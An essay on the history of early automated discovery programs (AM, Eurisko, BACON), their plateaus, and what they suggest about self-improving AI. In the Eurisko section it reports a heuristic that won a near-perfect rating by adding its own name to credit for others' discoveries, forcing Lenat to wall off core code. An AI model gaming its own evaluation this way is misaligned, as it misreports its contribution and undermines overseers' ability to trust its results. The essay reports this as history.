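# Why early automated discovery systems plateaued, and what that says about self-improving AI

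## What were automated discovery systems, and what counts as a plateau?

Automated discovery systems are computer programs that search for concepts, conjectures or scientific laws that their programmers have not written into them. AI researchers built the best-known early ones between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, mostly at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford, began with basic concepts about sets and arrived at numbers and primes. Its successor, Eurisko, worked on mathematics and also designed fleets for a war game. BACON, from Carnegie Mellon, recovered known physical laws from tables of measurements. AM in particular raised large hopes, but as Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems*, no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

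The reasons such programs plateaued matter in practice again because AI companies now use AI systems for part of their own research. Forecasts of where that leads depend partly on whether these systems will run out of improvements to find.

### The discovery loop

Most of these programs repeat the same cycle, whatever their subject. The program generates a candidate, tests it, rates its value, stores it if the rating is good, and builds on what it has stored. This cycle is the discovery loop, and a toy arithmetic program is enough to show its parts.

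Suppose the toy starts with addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its representation, the language in which it writes its concepts, allows operations that take one or two numbers and return a number. Its generator, the part that proposes candidates, has a single rule, which takes an operation with two inputs and uses the same number for both. Lenat (1982) used this rule as an example in *The Nature of Heuristics*. It turns f(x, y) into g(x) = f(x, x), so addition becomes doubling, multiplication becomes squaring, and subtraction becomes an operation that always returns zero.

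A test then supplies facts about the candidates. The toy runs all three on the numbers from 1 to 10 and records the answers. The evaluator, which decides what to keep, could use a crude score for variety. Doubling and squaring each give ten different answers and score well, while the third operation gives ten zeros and scores badly. Memory stores the operations that are kept, so the generator can also use doubling and squaring in the next round.

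The next pass produces nothing new, because doubling and squaring each take one number and the rule needs an operation that takes two. Haase drew a general condition from this kind of failure and called it closure, meaning that the concepts a program forms must be usable as inputs to the process that formed them. Adding more rules fixes the toy example. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, listed about ten ways his program made new concepts, including inverting an operation and composing two operations. Inverting squaring gives the square root, which, when tested on the numbers from 1 to 100, has whole-number answers only for the ten perfect squares. Composing doubling with itself gives multiplication by four, which the program can compose again.

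When a discovery program reuses its results as inputs, the number of candidates grows quickly. Ten operations can be composed in 100 ordered pairs. Adding those 100 results to the original ten gives 12,100 pairs in the next round. Haase pointed out that one pass over a fixed vocabulary yields a space small enough to list in full, whereas a space built by reusing its own results grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Most candidates are of no interest. The share worth keeping is the hit rate, and a discovery program stays productive only while that rate holds up.

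### Heuristics, slots and Lisp

The programs relied on heuristics to avoid searching everything. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests what to try, avoid or value, without a guarantee. It usually has a condition and an action. For example, one of AM's heuristics was roughly that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, AM should consider a weaker version of the test. Lenat gave AM about 250 heuristics and used the same ones to propose candidates and to prune them, so the generator and evaluator overlapped. He thought heuristics were rarely more than "compiled hindsight", which makes it hard to write good ones for a field before anyone has worked in it.

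AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 named slots, which Lenat called "facets" in his thesis. The slots held such things as the concept's definition, examples and generalisations, and a number rating its worth. The program started with 115 concepts, most of their slots blank, and all it did was choose a slot and fill it. It ordered this work using an agenda, a list of pending tasks with reasons and priority scores. If it produced a new concept and rated it highly enough, it created a record for that concept, and the blank slots in the record led to more tasks.

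Eurisko kept the same scheme and rated worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* lists the set union operation with a worth of 650. An energy gun in the war game began at 500 and fell to 100 because ships that carried it kept losing simulated battles.

Lenat wrote both programs in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s. A Lisp program is a nested list, and lists are also the main kind of data that Lisp programs handle. For example, (PLUS X X) is both a list of three items and an instruction to add X to itself. A program can therefore take that list out of a slot, replace PLUS with TIMES, and run the result, which squares X instead of doubling it.

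Lenat later described AM in these terms, as a program whose basic actions were changes to pieces of Lisp code. In Eurisko, he stored heuristics as concepts with slots so that they could examine and rewrite one another. He also let Eurisko edit the code for its own main loop. Lisp made such edits easy but no more likely to be useful, and Lenat reported that attempts to have Eurisko modify its control code had always caused bugs.

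### From DENDRAL to Cyrano

The line starts with DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues began at Stanford in 1965. DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrogram, a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) called it the first notable AI program to mechanise an activity of the scientific method. In the 1970s, a follow-up called Meta-DENDRAL produced general rules for reading spectra from examples that chemists had already interpreted. Its builders fixed the task and the data, whereas Lenat's program AM, as he stressed, had to find its own data and manage its own time.

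Lenat's thesis on AM is dated July 1976, and he conceived Eurisko in the same year. Pat Langley began BACON at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and others. The program looked for formulas that fit numerical data. Eurisko's fleets won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat published his main account of the program's design in 1983. Late in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project in Austin, Texas, to write down everyday knowledge in a form programs can use. Meanwhile, Ken Haase rebuilt much of AM and Eurisko at MIT. That work led to his own discovery program, Cyrano, which he was still building when he described it in March 1987.

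### Discovery, rediscovery and self-improvement

AM rediscovered prime numbers, which people had known about for more than two thousand years. Lenat acknowledged that "new" in his thesis usually means new to the program. A rediscovery can still be evidence about a method. If general rules lead from sets to primes, and nobody fitted the rules to that result, the same rules might work where nobody knows the answer. But it is hard to avoid fitting the rules to the result. Lenat warned against adding a heuristic that leads only to one desired discovery, because AM would then appear to find by general means what its programmer had put in.

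The world a program can examine also limits what it can discover. Lenat wrote in 1983 that a program given a simulator built on Newton's laws could run any number of experiments and would at best rediscover Newtonian mechanics. By then he had adopted a stricter standard, which required a discovery program to use the same methods in several fields and make at least a few useful discoveries that were new to mankind. He conceded that AM did not meet this standard well but held that Eurisko did.

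Lenat's 1983 model of discovery covers both finding better results and improving the process for finding them. In the main cycle, the program gathers examples, notices patterns, forms and tests hypotheses, and then defines new terms that make the most useful hypotheses shorter to state. Occasionally it must also form new heuristics, and on rare occasions it must change its representation. Lenat added these last two steps after seeing how AM behaved. A program that could carry them out well would get better at making discoveries, including finding further heuristics. This would be a small case of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the means by which it makes its next improvement.

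The statistician I. J. Good had already made a broader version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns, asking whether each gain in ability, when the system uses it to improve itself, produces enough further gain to keep the process going.

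### Three kinds of plateau

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of worthwhile results. It can occur within one run of a program, across successive versions, or in a whole line of research.

When a single run stops producing discoveries, the program is still working but has little left to try. When Eurisko ran short of ideas for its war game, the agenda for the game shrank, and days later the program merged it back into a general agenda for games. But a quiet spell alone is weak evidence of a plateau. Lenat built Eurisko to stay with a topic through dull stretches because he thought developing fields often appear to stagnate and then revive in occasional bursts. How long a lull must last to count as a plateau depends on how far apart the bursts usually come.

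A series of versions plateaus when each revision by the programmer adds less than the one before. Showing this requires running the versions in the same field, from comparable starting concepts, and judging their output by the same standard. The early projects rarely allow such a comparison. Eurisko was used in fields where AM had never been tried, and Cyrano in 1987 had not advanced far enough for Haase to learn how to prune its candidates.

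People can also abandon a line of research. Haase remarked that AI projects are usually "let lie" after a brief period of attention, and he thought it somewhat unusual that Lenat followed up AM's failures. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) dated his work on AM and Eurisko to 1975–1984. He then moved on to Cyc, having concluded that learning programs know too little to keep going. Researchers also leave because a grant ends or another subject looks more promising, and neither is evidence that the program had reached a limit.

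Confusing these cases can lead to underestimating or overestimating a program. A run that has stopped producing results may need only new material. AM was almost as productive in plane geometry as in its original field once Lenat had supplied about twenty geometric concepts, so exhaustion in one field would not have shown that the method had reached its limit. But a person supplied those concepts, so they should not be credited to the program when estimating how far it can get alone. Abandonment does not measure a program's limits. The lack of new results from Eurisko after 1984 is not evidence of a ceiling, because Lenat had moved to another project. The best evidence for assessing Good's argument would be a series of versions in which each program built the next, but Lenat did the rebuilding between AM and Eurisko.

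### The rival explanations

In October 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained to an AI mailing list that, more than ten years later, nobody understood why AM had worked or why it had stopped. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) blamed the lack of follow-up studies. Researchers had offered several explanations but had rigorously tested none of them. The main explanations, including his own, are these.

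- In 1976 Lenat blamed heuristic decay, meaning that AM's rules fitted its starting concepts and lost their power in the areas that the program went on to create.
- Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, shifted the weight in 1984 to the representation: AM did well because mathematical ideas are short expressions in Lisp, and a program is in trouble once useful new concepts stop being short.
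- G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued, also in 1984, that the published account of AM credited the program with more than it had done.
- A failure of closure was Haase's explanation in 1987: part of AM produced concepts that the same part could not take as input.
- Missing knowledge is the explanation of Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, who concluded that a program needs a massive share of what people commonly know before it can keep learning.
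- Too little computing power was the limit that Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected to find, and they rejected it in the same paper.
- The evaluator limit, on which a program cannot tell its good results from its bad ones, goes back to an admission by Lenat in 1976 that AM rested on a "convenient falsehood": that a brief investigation is enough to estimate a concept's worth.
- Dietterich himself suspected in 1987 that AM's operators had happened to generate a space dense in interesting concepts, in which case neither the heuristics nor Lisp explained its success.

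## What did Eurisko achieve, and where did it stall?

Lenat built Eurisko because AM had no way to find good heuristics for the new areas it opened up. He first planned to have AM study heuristics as another subject, alongside sets and numbers, and look for new ones with the methods it had used to find primes. This was much harder than he expected. For years the new rules were mostly useless or worse, and they improved only after Lenat split each rule's long blocks of code into many small slots. By the time he submitted his main paper on Eurisko, in August 1982, he had tried the program in eight fields, with very uneven results.

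### Rules that act on rules

Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same kind of record it used for sets and laser guns, so one heuristic could work on another without a separate mechanism. One heuristic suggested generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Heuristics counted as operations, so Eurisko also applied this one to its own successful heuristics.

Lenat had seen no need for a separate class of rules about rules, but Eurisko defined one. It kept the class because, in its records, a rule usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat attributed this to the work of testing. To judge a new rule, the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts with it, which took about ten times the effort of testing one concept, so evidence about new rules accumulated slowly.

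Eurisko's most general heuristics did badly. They included standard search methods such as hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help. Few of these methods produced a useful result, and their ratings stayed low. Lenat found that devising a specific rule for a new situation was usually more efficient than spending the extra time to follow a very general one.

Many records carried two ratings. The record for the energy gun in the war game had one rating for the weapon's value on a ship and another for the record's value to the program. The second rating fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko searched for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

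Eurisko could also revise its own slots, because each kind of slot had a record of what could fill it and which concepts could have it. One heuristic proposed splitting a slot when it held three times the average number of entries. During the work on chips, the slot for a device's parts filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions and other components. Lenat counted about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics. Though Eurisko rarely created new kinds of slots, he considered this among the most important things the program could do in the long run.

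Eurisko's main loop was also a record. It chose a topic such as games, then a task within it, then a heuristic for that task, and it logged the time and the outcome. These logs helped Eurisko catch faulty rules, such as those whose quick preliminary check took longer than the full check, and detect when it might be stuck in an endless loop.

Lenat had stored the loop this way so that Eurisko could improve it, but its changes always caused bugs, which he attributed to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. He also had to stop the heuristics from modifying a small core of code, after one of them earned a near-perfect rating by adding its own name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries. Eurisko learned new heuristics and slots, but it never improved the procedure that ran them.

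### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in the science-fiction game Traveller. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, then fought other players' fleets. The battles involved little tactical skill, so the design usually decided the winner. The rules ran to well over a hundred pages. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, with roughly ten values for each, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet. A single ship had something like 10^50 combinations of settings before the rules excluded any.

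Lenat specified the game's rules by entering 146 concepts by hand, ranging from "game" and "weapon" to particular kinds of gun and damage. He added three heuristics for managing simulated battles, which checked whether a battle had ended, projected a likely winner and looked for stalemates. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. This fleet was close to the one the game's designers believed was the best possible, based on their own computer model.

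Eurisko altered this fleet, discarded any version that broke the game's rules, and had the remaining versions fight simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each. The changes were random at first. After a battle, the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule fit the records, it designed new fleets that each followed one of those rules and violated the others, then had them fight. The rules that passed these tests guided the next round of changes.

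Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, and it tried a very different design next because such a cycle suggested that small changes would not help.

The simulations had taken 1,300 hours on a Xerox Lisp machine by August 1982. Eurisko had simulated about 10,000 battles before the first tournament, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile based on interviews with Lenat. Lenat reviewed the results roughly every twelve hours of machine time, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

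Over the battles, the fleets shifted towards more and smaller ships with heavier armour. Eurisko also inferred from the battles that the best choice in almost every design decision was close to the limit but not at it. Lenat called this the "nearly extreme" heuristic. For example, the final ships had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and one of each type of small weapon instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of the 100 allowed.

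*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by the player collins355, reproduces the published fleet list. It shows 75 ships of the main type, each a hollowed-out planetoid of 11,100 tons carrying missiles and costing about 13 billion credits. The other 21 ships included some odd specialists. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat had been the only survivor on its side, and the enemy could not hit it in round after round. Eurisko made this a design rule and added a tiny, very agile, purely defensive ship to the fleet. It then searched for a ship that could destroy one like it, in case an opponent had the same idea, and arrived at a slow, unarmoured hulk with the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator, a weapon that is easy to aim but useless against armour.

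The first tournament took place in San Mateo, California, on the Fourth of July weekend of 1981. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with huge guns and light armour. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, but those losses were 16 per cent of Eurisko's fleet and 25 per cent of the enemy's. Eurisko then had 81 ships left against 15. The count was 70 against 11 after the second exchange and 46 against 1 after the fourth, and the fifth destroyed the enemy's last ship.

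Only the first opponent fought to the end. The second did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the later ones gave up within a round or two. The finalist had a fleet similar to Lenat's, with heavy armour and few large weapons, but nothing that could hit the tiny defensive ship. The finalist surrendered without firing after Lenat explained that, if the battle went badly, he would leave that ship alone at the front, withdraw and repair all the others, and then start again, as often as necessary.

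Lenat acknowledged that Eurisko's designs exploited "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules and were of little use to real navies. For example, a hit on the crew cut the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat pointed out that the goal had been to win a tournament, and he thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because most human designers carried over rules from real warfare.

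Only part of the fleet depended on loopholes. In *CT Only*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete argued that the main battle line was legitimate and applied Lanchester's law, a result from military theory that a side's strength rises faster than its numbers. He objected only to the lifeboat trick. Another player thought the fleet should never have qualified, because it relied on fuel tanks that the ships dropped on the way to battle.

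People, including the 1981 runner-up, had also found part of the design for themselves. At the end of that year Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, listed rule changes for the next season in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982). He noted that armoured "rocks" with nuclear missiles had won the tournaments, contrary to many expectations. He also complained that designers were buying single batteries of many weapons merely to absorb damage. Eurisko's ships did this with their lasers. The program's clearest advantages over the best human design were therefore that its fleet included an unhittable ship and went further in the same direction.

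### The second win

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, and that in the first year the program could not have found a winning fleet in a week. In 1982 it could, because many of the general heuristics from 1981 still held. Lenat had some earlier warning, though, because Housman's draft, which already proposed dropping repairs and ending unhittable ships, was among Lenat's computer files in February 1982, five months before the event.

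Unlike the old fleet, the new one consisted mostly of very fast ships with no armour. Eurisko used the "nearly extreme" heuristic to design a ship with practically no defence. This ship decided the final, where the opponent again resigned without firing.

The 1982 win is better evidence of learning than the 1981 win, because Eurisko reused heuristics it had formed under different conditions. A program that had only searched for one good fleet would have had to start again. But the 1982 win is much harder to check, because the 1981 fleet appeared in a gaming magazine, while Pete searched for the composition of the 1982 fleet decades later and could not find it. Without that design, or a trial of the program on the new rules with its old heuristics removed, nobody can tell how much those heuristics contributed.

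Eurisko did not compete a third time, and its tournament record ended without a loss. In his 1983 paper, Lenat was looking forward to that summer's tournament, for which the rules would again force a complete redesign. He later told Johnson that he withdrew after the organisers threatened to discontinue the event if he entered and won again.

### Mathematics

Lenat first applied Eurisko to mathematics, starting it from the same set theory concepts as AM. With the computer scientists Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, he had condensed most of AM's heuristics into 50 more general ones. Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. It spent about half its time on useful objects and operations, and the rest on what Lenat called "awful" concepts and on rare but slow attempts to create new heuristics and slots.

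In a longer run, the program had about 200 mathematical concepts to work with. Over some 500 hours it considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful new kinds of slot. The program therefore found one good heuristic for every 90 or so candidates, or one every 45 hours.

One of the heuristics concerned inverse operations. Eurisko could multiply two numbers quickly, but it took a long time to find all the ways to factor a number. From this and similar experiences, it formed the rule that before using an inverse function even once, it should look for a fast way to compute it. New functions were often duds because they were closely related to a constant, to the function that returns its input unchanged, or to the function from which the program had built them. Three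 of the new slots let heuristics test for these cases.

The rule about inverses is sensible advice in almost any field that involves computation. Eurisko produced no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that generations of mathematicians might have left little for a program to find by simple induction and analogy, or that he might have organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly and traditionally. He did not test either explanation.

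This is the closest Eurisko's published results come to showing a stall, but the figures do not show a plateau. Lenat gave totals for the 500 hours without saying when the good concepts appeared. We therefore can't tell whether the eleven heuristics all came in the first hundred hours, which would suggest that the program had stopped making progress, or were spread evenly over the run, which would suggest that more time would have produced more.

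### Programming and chips

Programming was the field most relevant to self-improvement, since Eurisko was itself a Lisp program. Lenat gave it records for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own. The Lisp function EQ checks whether two items are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. Eurisko found from examples that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL. It then tried running the quick EQ test first, which made EQUAL faster. This surprised Lenat, because a well-built EQUAL should not have gained any speed. The program had exposed a small bug in that version of Lisp, which the system's programmers then fixed.

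Eurisko then searched its own code for places where it could swap the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL. Replacing EQUAL with EQ mostly introduced bugs, and the reverse was mostly useless, though a few changes were improvements. Other experiments damaged the Lisp system it was running in.

Lenat concluded that a large program is so carefully engineered that almost any random change causes an error. Eurisko could make sensible changes only to functions that he had already broken up into slots, where each piece of code was short and had a known purpose. Half of its own functions were not in that form.

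Chip design was Eurisko's most recent field and, with Traveller, its most successful. Eurisko searched for devices for three-dimensional chips, whose circuits are stacked in layers. It generated a device, worked out its inputs and outputs, checked whether these amounted to a useful function, and rated the result on criteria such as size, speed and power. At first it worked at the level of electric fields and doped regions (areas of silicon with added impurities), and it quickly reinvented standard components such as the MOSFET, the most common type of transistor. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who served as the project's expert, decided that this level was too low, so the team switched to working with the paths along which current flows.

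There, heuristics that favoured symmetry soon led to a device that computes two logical functions at once, NAND and OR, from only seven regions of material. It became the basic building block of the team's stacked designs. Johnson reported a less practical find, a new memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took around ten times as long as the one for Traveller.

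### Why the results differed between fields

Lenat listed conditions that make a field suitable for a program like Eurisko. People should have explored the field as little as possible, and its space of possibilities should be too large to search by hand. Good finds should be neither too common nor too rare, a condition that chip design met. If one candidate in five were good, nobody would need such a program, and if only one in a billion were, no computer of the 1980s could have searched enough candidates.

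The program must also be able to run its own experiments. Lenat explained in his companion paper that this restricted it to fields a computer can simulate or formalise, such as mathematics, games and programming. A program that proposed a genetics experiment would have to wait for a person to carry it out.

Traveller and chip design fitted Lenat's list of conditions best, and they were the two fields in which Eurisko found both valuable designs and useful new heuristics. Lenat admitted that the argument was circular, since he had derived the conditions from these same results, and he said that only work in new fields could test it. Chip design also received more than 10,000 hours of computing, compared with 500 for the mathematics run, so some of the gap between their results may reflect computing time. The standard of success differed too, because almost any useful result in an unexplored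 field is new, while in number theory a program has to get past everything that mathematicians already know.

In a smaller experiment that offers a cleaner comparison, Lenat had Eurisko simulate animals that competed and passed on mutations. It learned rules about which changes go well together, for example that an animal that gets worse at fighting should also get better at sensing predators. The simulated species hardly improved with random mutations but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. Lenat said that nobody knew whether the idea of guided mutation had any biological validity.

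### How the project ended

Lenat's 1983 paper reads as a report on work in progress. He planned to concentrate on three-dimensional chips and to study how the program could find new slots and detect when its representation no longer suited its methods. He did not describe a limit that Eurisko had reached. Johnson's August 1984 profile still presented Eurisko as a working program with bugs to fix.

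A few months later Lenat gave up his Stanford professorship to start Cyc, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) identifies his new employer as the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium. He did not base his conclusion that learning programs know too little on an experiment in which Eurisko was given more knowledge or more time and failed to improve.

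Other researchers could not easily run that experiment. The programmer White_Flame recounts in the web page *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat guarded Eurisko's code closely, published few implementation details, and later said he had kept no copy. Haase's rebuilding work at MIT was an exception. A commenter in the forum thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO* looked for successors and found almost none, and found nobody arguing that the approach was a dead end.

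The code turned up in November 2023, three months after Lenat's death. White_Flame searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found his old Stanford directory in a public archive, with AM, Eurisko and files on Traveller. The directory had been password-protected during his lifetime. Another enthusiast soon had Eurisko running, almost unchanged, on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat wrote it. The *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms that the program runs but gives no results from it. A long run on modern hardware, logging when each worthwhile concept appears, could supply the measurement missing from the 1983 paper.

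## What did BACON discover, and what did it have to be given?

BACON is a series of formula-finding programs, numbered up to BACON.6 and named after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to build its theories from observations. Its public record is fuller than Eurisko's, because Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow described its rules, data and derivations in papers and in a 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*.

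Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the program rediscovered versions of the ideal gas law, Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law of electric force, Ohm's law, and Galileo's laws for the pendulum and for constant acceleration. BACON.4 added Snell's law of refraction, Black's law of heat and several results from early chemistry. These were all rediscoveries, so BACON's achievement depends on how much of the original discoverers' work the program repeated and how much its developers had done beforehand.

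### Three rules and Kepler's law

BACON finds a relation between two quantities with three heuristics, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state as follows:

- If two quantities rise together, form their ratio.
- If one falls as the other rises, form their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has that value.

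BACON treats each new ratio or product like a measured quantity, so it can form ratios of products and products of ratios. It therefore meets Haase's closure condition.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its orbital period, P. Three planets are enough to show how BACON searches for the law, with D measured in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
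|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so the program forms D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P². The values of D³/P² are nearly constant, and the program proposes as a law that D³/P² is constant.

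The values in that column differ by about 0.3 per cent, so somebody has to set a tolerance. If it is too tight, the program misses the law and goes on multiplying and dividing, and if it is too loose, the program accepts a wrong law early. BACON's developers thought scientists had sometimes accepted wrong laws in this way, and suggested that BACON could imitate this by starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it later.

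BACON.1 found Kepler's law from data on three imaginary planets, at distances of 1, 4 and 9 with periods of 1, 8 and 27. Its developers said in their book that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law exactly. Albrecht Heeffer, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, made this a central complaint. His *Models of Scientific Discovery* shows that a quadratic formula, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5, fits the same three points, and argues that BACON.1 found Kepler's law instead because its developers had set up the rules to find it.

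The quadratic is a weak rival to Kepler's law. Its three adjustable constants let it pass through any three such points, and it gives the real Mercury a negative orbital period. But three invented points could not have ruled it out. BACON.1 arrived at Kepler's law because its representation consists of products and ratios, which can produce D³/P² in only three steps. This representation suits much of classical physics, where many laws are products of powers.

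BACON.3 had a harder task. It received distances for six planets and a series of angles giving each planet's position. From the angles it calculated how far each planet moved round the Sun per day, about 4.09 degrees for Mercury and 0.083 for Jupiter. It then found that the cube of the distance times the square of this daily motion was nearly the same for all six. Heeffer found that the distances were almost identical to those Kepler used in 1618, but he found no table of such angles in Kepler's book.

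### How BACON.4 arrived at specific heat

Some laws depend on things that are not numbers, such as which substance is in a container. If someone mixes a kilogram of water at 20°C with a kilogram of water at 80°C, the mixture settles at 50°C. If the hot kilogram is mercury instead, the mixture reaches only about 22°C. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained such results by giving each substance a number of its own, its specific heat. The final temperature is then an average of the two starting temperatures, with each weighted by mass times specific heat:

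T = (c₁M₁T₁ + c₂M₂T₂) / (c₁M₁ + c₂M₂)

BACON.4 changed one variable at a time. It first varied only the second temperature, T₂, and found that the final temperature followed a straight line, T = aT₂ + b. It repeated the experiment with other values of T₁ and then treated a and b as measurements. The slope a did not depend on T₁, while b was proportional to it. The program then varied the two masses in the same way, and at each level it looked for laws governing the constants from the level below.

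The names of substances cannot go into a formula. When BACON.4 replaced the water in the second container with mercury and then with alcohol, three of its constants changed. The program created a new number for each substance and copied its value from one of those constants. The new numbers matched that constant by definition, but the other two constants also varied in step with them, which the definition did not guarantee. When the program put mercury in the first container as well, the stored numbers still worked. With water set at 1, they were 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl alcohol, the specific heats of the two liquids.

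In deriving Black's law, the program introduced a quantity that was not in its input. Black's law is also a fairer test than Kepler's, because Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) reported in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they had debugged the early versions mainly on the laws of Kepler, Ohm and Snell, without Black's law in mind. They acknowledged in a footnote that their published derivation for BACON.4 was incomplete, but said the one for BACON.5 was correct.

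BACON.5 had a built-in assumption that when two objects have the same kinds of properties, the law will treat them alike. For Black's law, this meant that once the program had found how the first liquid entered the formula, it could guess the rest. Other versions found the law without this assumption, but they had to search more.

Bradshaw and colleagues then sketched a program that would know still more at the start: that there is a quantity of heat, that it adds up when objects are combined, and that none of it is lost. The program would need almost no search, using the data only to show that specific heats were needed and to find their values. They did not build this version, but they remarked that the derivation becomes so obvious that it is hard to see why able eighteenth-century scientists had such trouble. Black's predecessors had the measurements for decades. In his textbook, Black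 blamed their confusion on failing to distinguish the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity. A program given that distinction would start with much of the discovery already made.

### Other kinds of discovery

*The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes separate programs that BACON's developers wrote for other parts of science. GLAUBER formed laws without numbers, such as that acids react with alkalis to form salts. STAHL inferred what substances are made of from the reactions they take part in, and it reproduced the reasoning behind phlogiston, a mistaken theory of burning. DALTON built structural models of chemical reactions, trying simple ones before complex ones.

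BACON also had no good way to find where a law stops holding. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, added one. Once it had a law, it changed one variable, doubling the step each time, until the law failed. It then located the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it. In a simulated experiment with 0.1 kg of water at 30°C and 5 kg of mercury, it found that Black's law held only when the mercury started between −18°C and 142°C. According to the law, those limits produce mixtures at 0°C and 100°C, where water freezes and boils. FAHRENHEIT then found formulas for how the limits shift with the water's starting temperature.

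### The objection that people had already done the hard part

The best-known criticism of BACON concerns its input. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that much of thinking is making sense of a messy situation, including deciding what matters and how to describe it. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of reading them, whereas BACON received only the two relevant columns of numbers. Chalmers and his colleagues accused BACON's developers of unintended hindsight and described the program's world as one of "hand-picked, pre-structured data", in a passage that Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary* reproduces.

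Chalmers and colleagues also argued that turning raw situations into neat tables cannot be separated, even in principle, from the work that comes after. This was meant to answer an obvious defence of BACON, that it models only the second step and a program built later will handle the first.

Refraction supplies the strongest evidence for the objection. Under Snell's law, when light passes from one medium into another, the sines of its angles to the perpendicular keep a fixed ratio. Seeing that the sines matter is most of the discovery, and BACON.4 received the sines instead of the angles. BACON.5 received the lengths of a triangle's sides, but as Heeffer pointed out, their ratio is the sine. BACON.4's table, as Heeffer reproduces it, does not look like measured data, because it inverts the ratio for light entering water and includes three impossible "sines" greater than 1.

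Heeffer also asked what would have happened with historical data. The standard tables came from Ptolemy, in the second century. In them, each ten-degree step in the angle of incidence adds exactly half a degree less to the angle of refraction than the step before. A quadratic fits these figures perfectly for all three pairs of materials. Since an early BACON.5 could fit polynomials, Heeffer concluded that it should have found this wrong law. Ptolemy's figures had probably been smoothed by a customary arithmetical method, and Kepler suspected that a later author, Witelo, had adjusted his table in the same way. Data that look raw may therefore contain somebody's theory, and a program that only fits formulas would return that theory as a law of light.

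### The defence

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw had already set out their main defence of BACON in 1981, in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*. They denied that scientific discovery is a single activity. Scientists design experiments, invent instruments, gather data, look for regularities, and form and test theories. They offered BACON as a model only of looking for regularities. The 1987 book guesses that this part takes up between 1 and 10 per cent of a scientist's time, though Heeffer thought even 1 per cent was high.

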